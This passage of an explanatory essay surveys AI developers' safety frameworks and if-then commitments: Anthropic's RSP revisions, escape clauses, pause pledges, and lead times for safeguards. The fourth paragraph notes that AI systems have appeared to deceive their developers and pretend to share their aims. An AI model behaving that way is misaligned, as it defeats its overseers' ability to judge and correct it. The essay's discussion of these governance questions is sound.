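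Anthropic (2026) described running into this problem when it published the third version of its safety framework. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

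A company that has made a burdensome promise also has a reason to overlook the warning sign that would trigger it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for changing its framework, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to pause. The earlier version also had an escape clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor without similar safeguards was about to reach the same threshold. Karnofsky had suggested such clauses so that careful developers would not fall behind. But if every company has one, a single careless competitor can allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

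Few companies made firm promises to pause development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they would do so if their safeguards were inadequate. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. It would be better for an outside body to run the tests and a regulator to enforce the result, as Karnofsky hopes will eventually happen.

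*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a more basic objection. If people had written such promises in 2020, they might have agreed to pause when an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things, and development has continued. People may have learned that these signs were less alarming than they seemed, or they may have become used to them. A promise should state in advance what evidence would justify changing it, so that it is easier to tell which of these has happened.

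Scher and colleagues add that a warning sign may come too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Safeguards also take time to build. If they take 18 months and a model could develop the dangerous ability six months after the warning sign, the developer has to start a year before the sign appears.

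Staged commitments postpone only part of the cost. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, would introduce it in steps, starting with openness between governments and measures to build trust. Some of the groundwork, such as research on how to verify a pause, is cheap enough that people who oppose a halt today can support it. Barak has doubts about a pause but thinks this research is important and wants a verified pause to remain an option.
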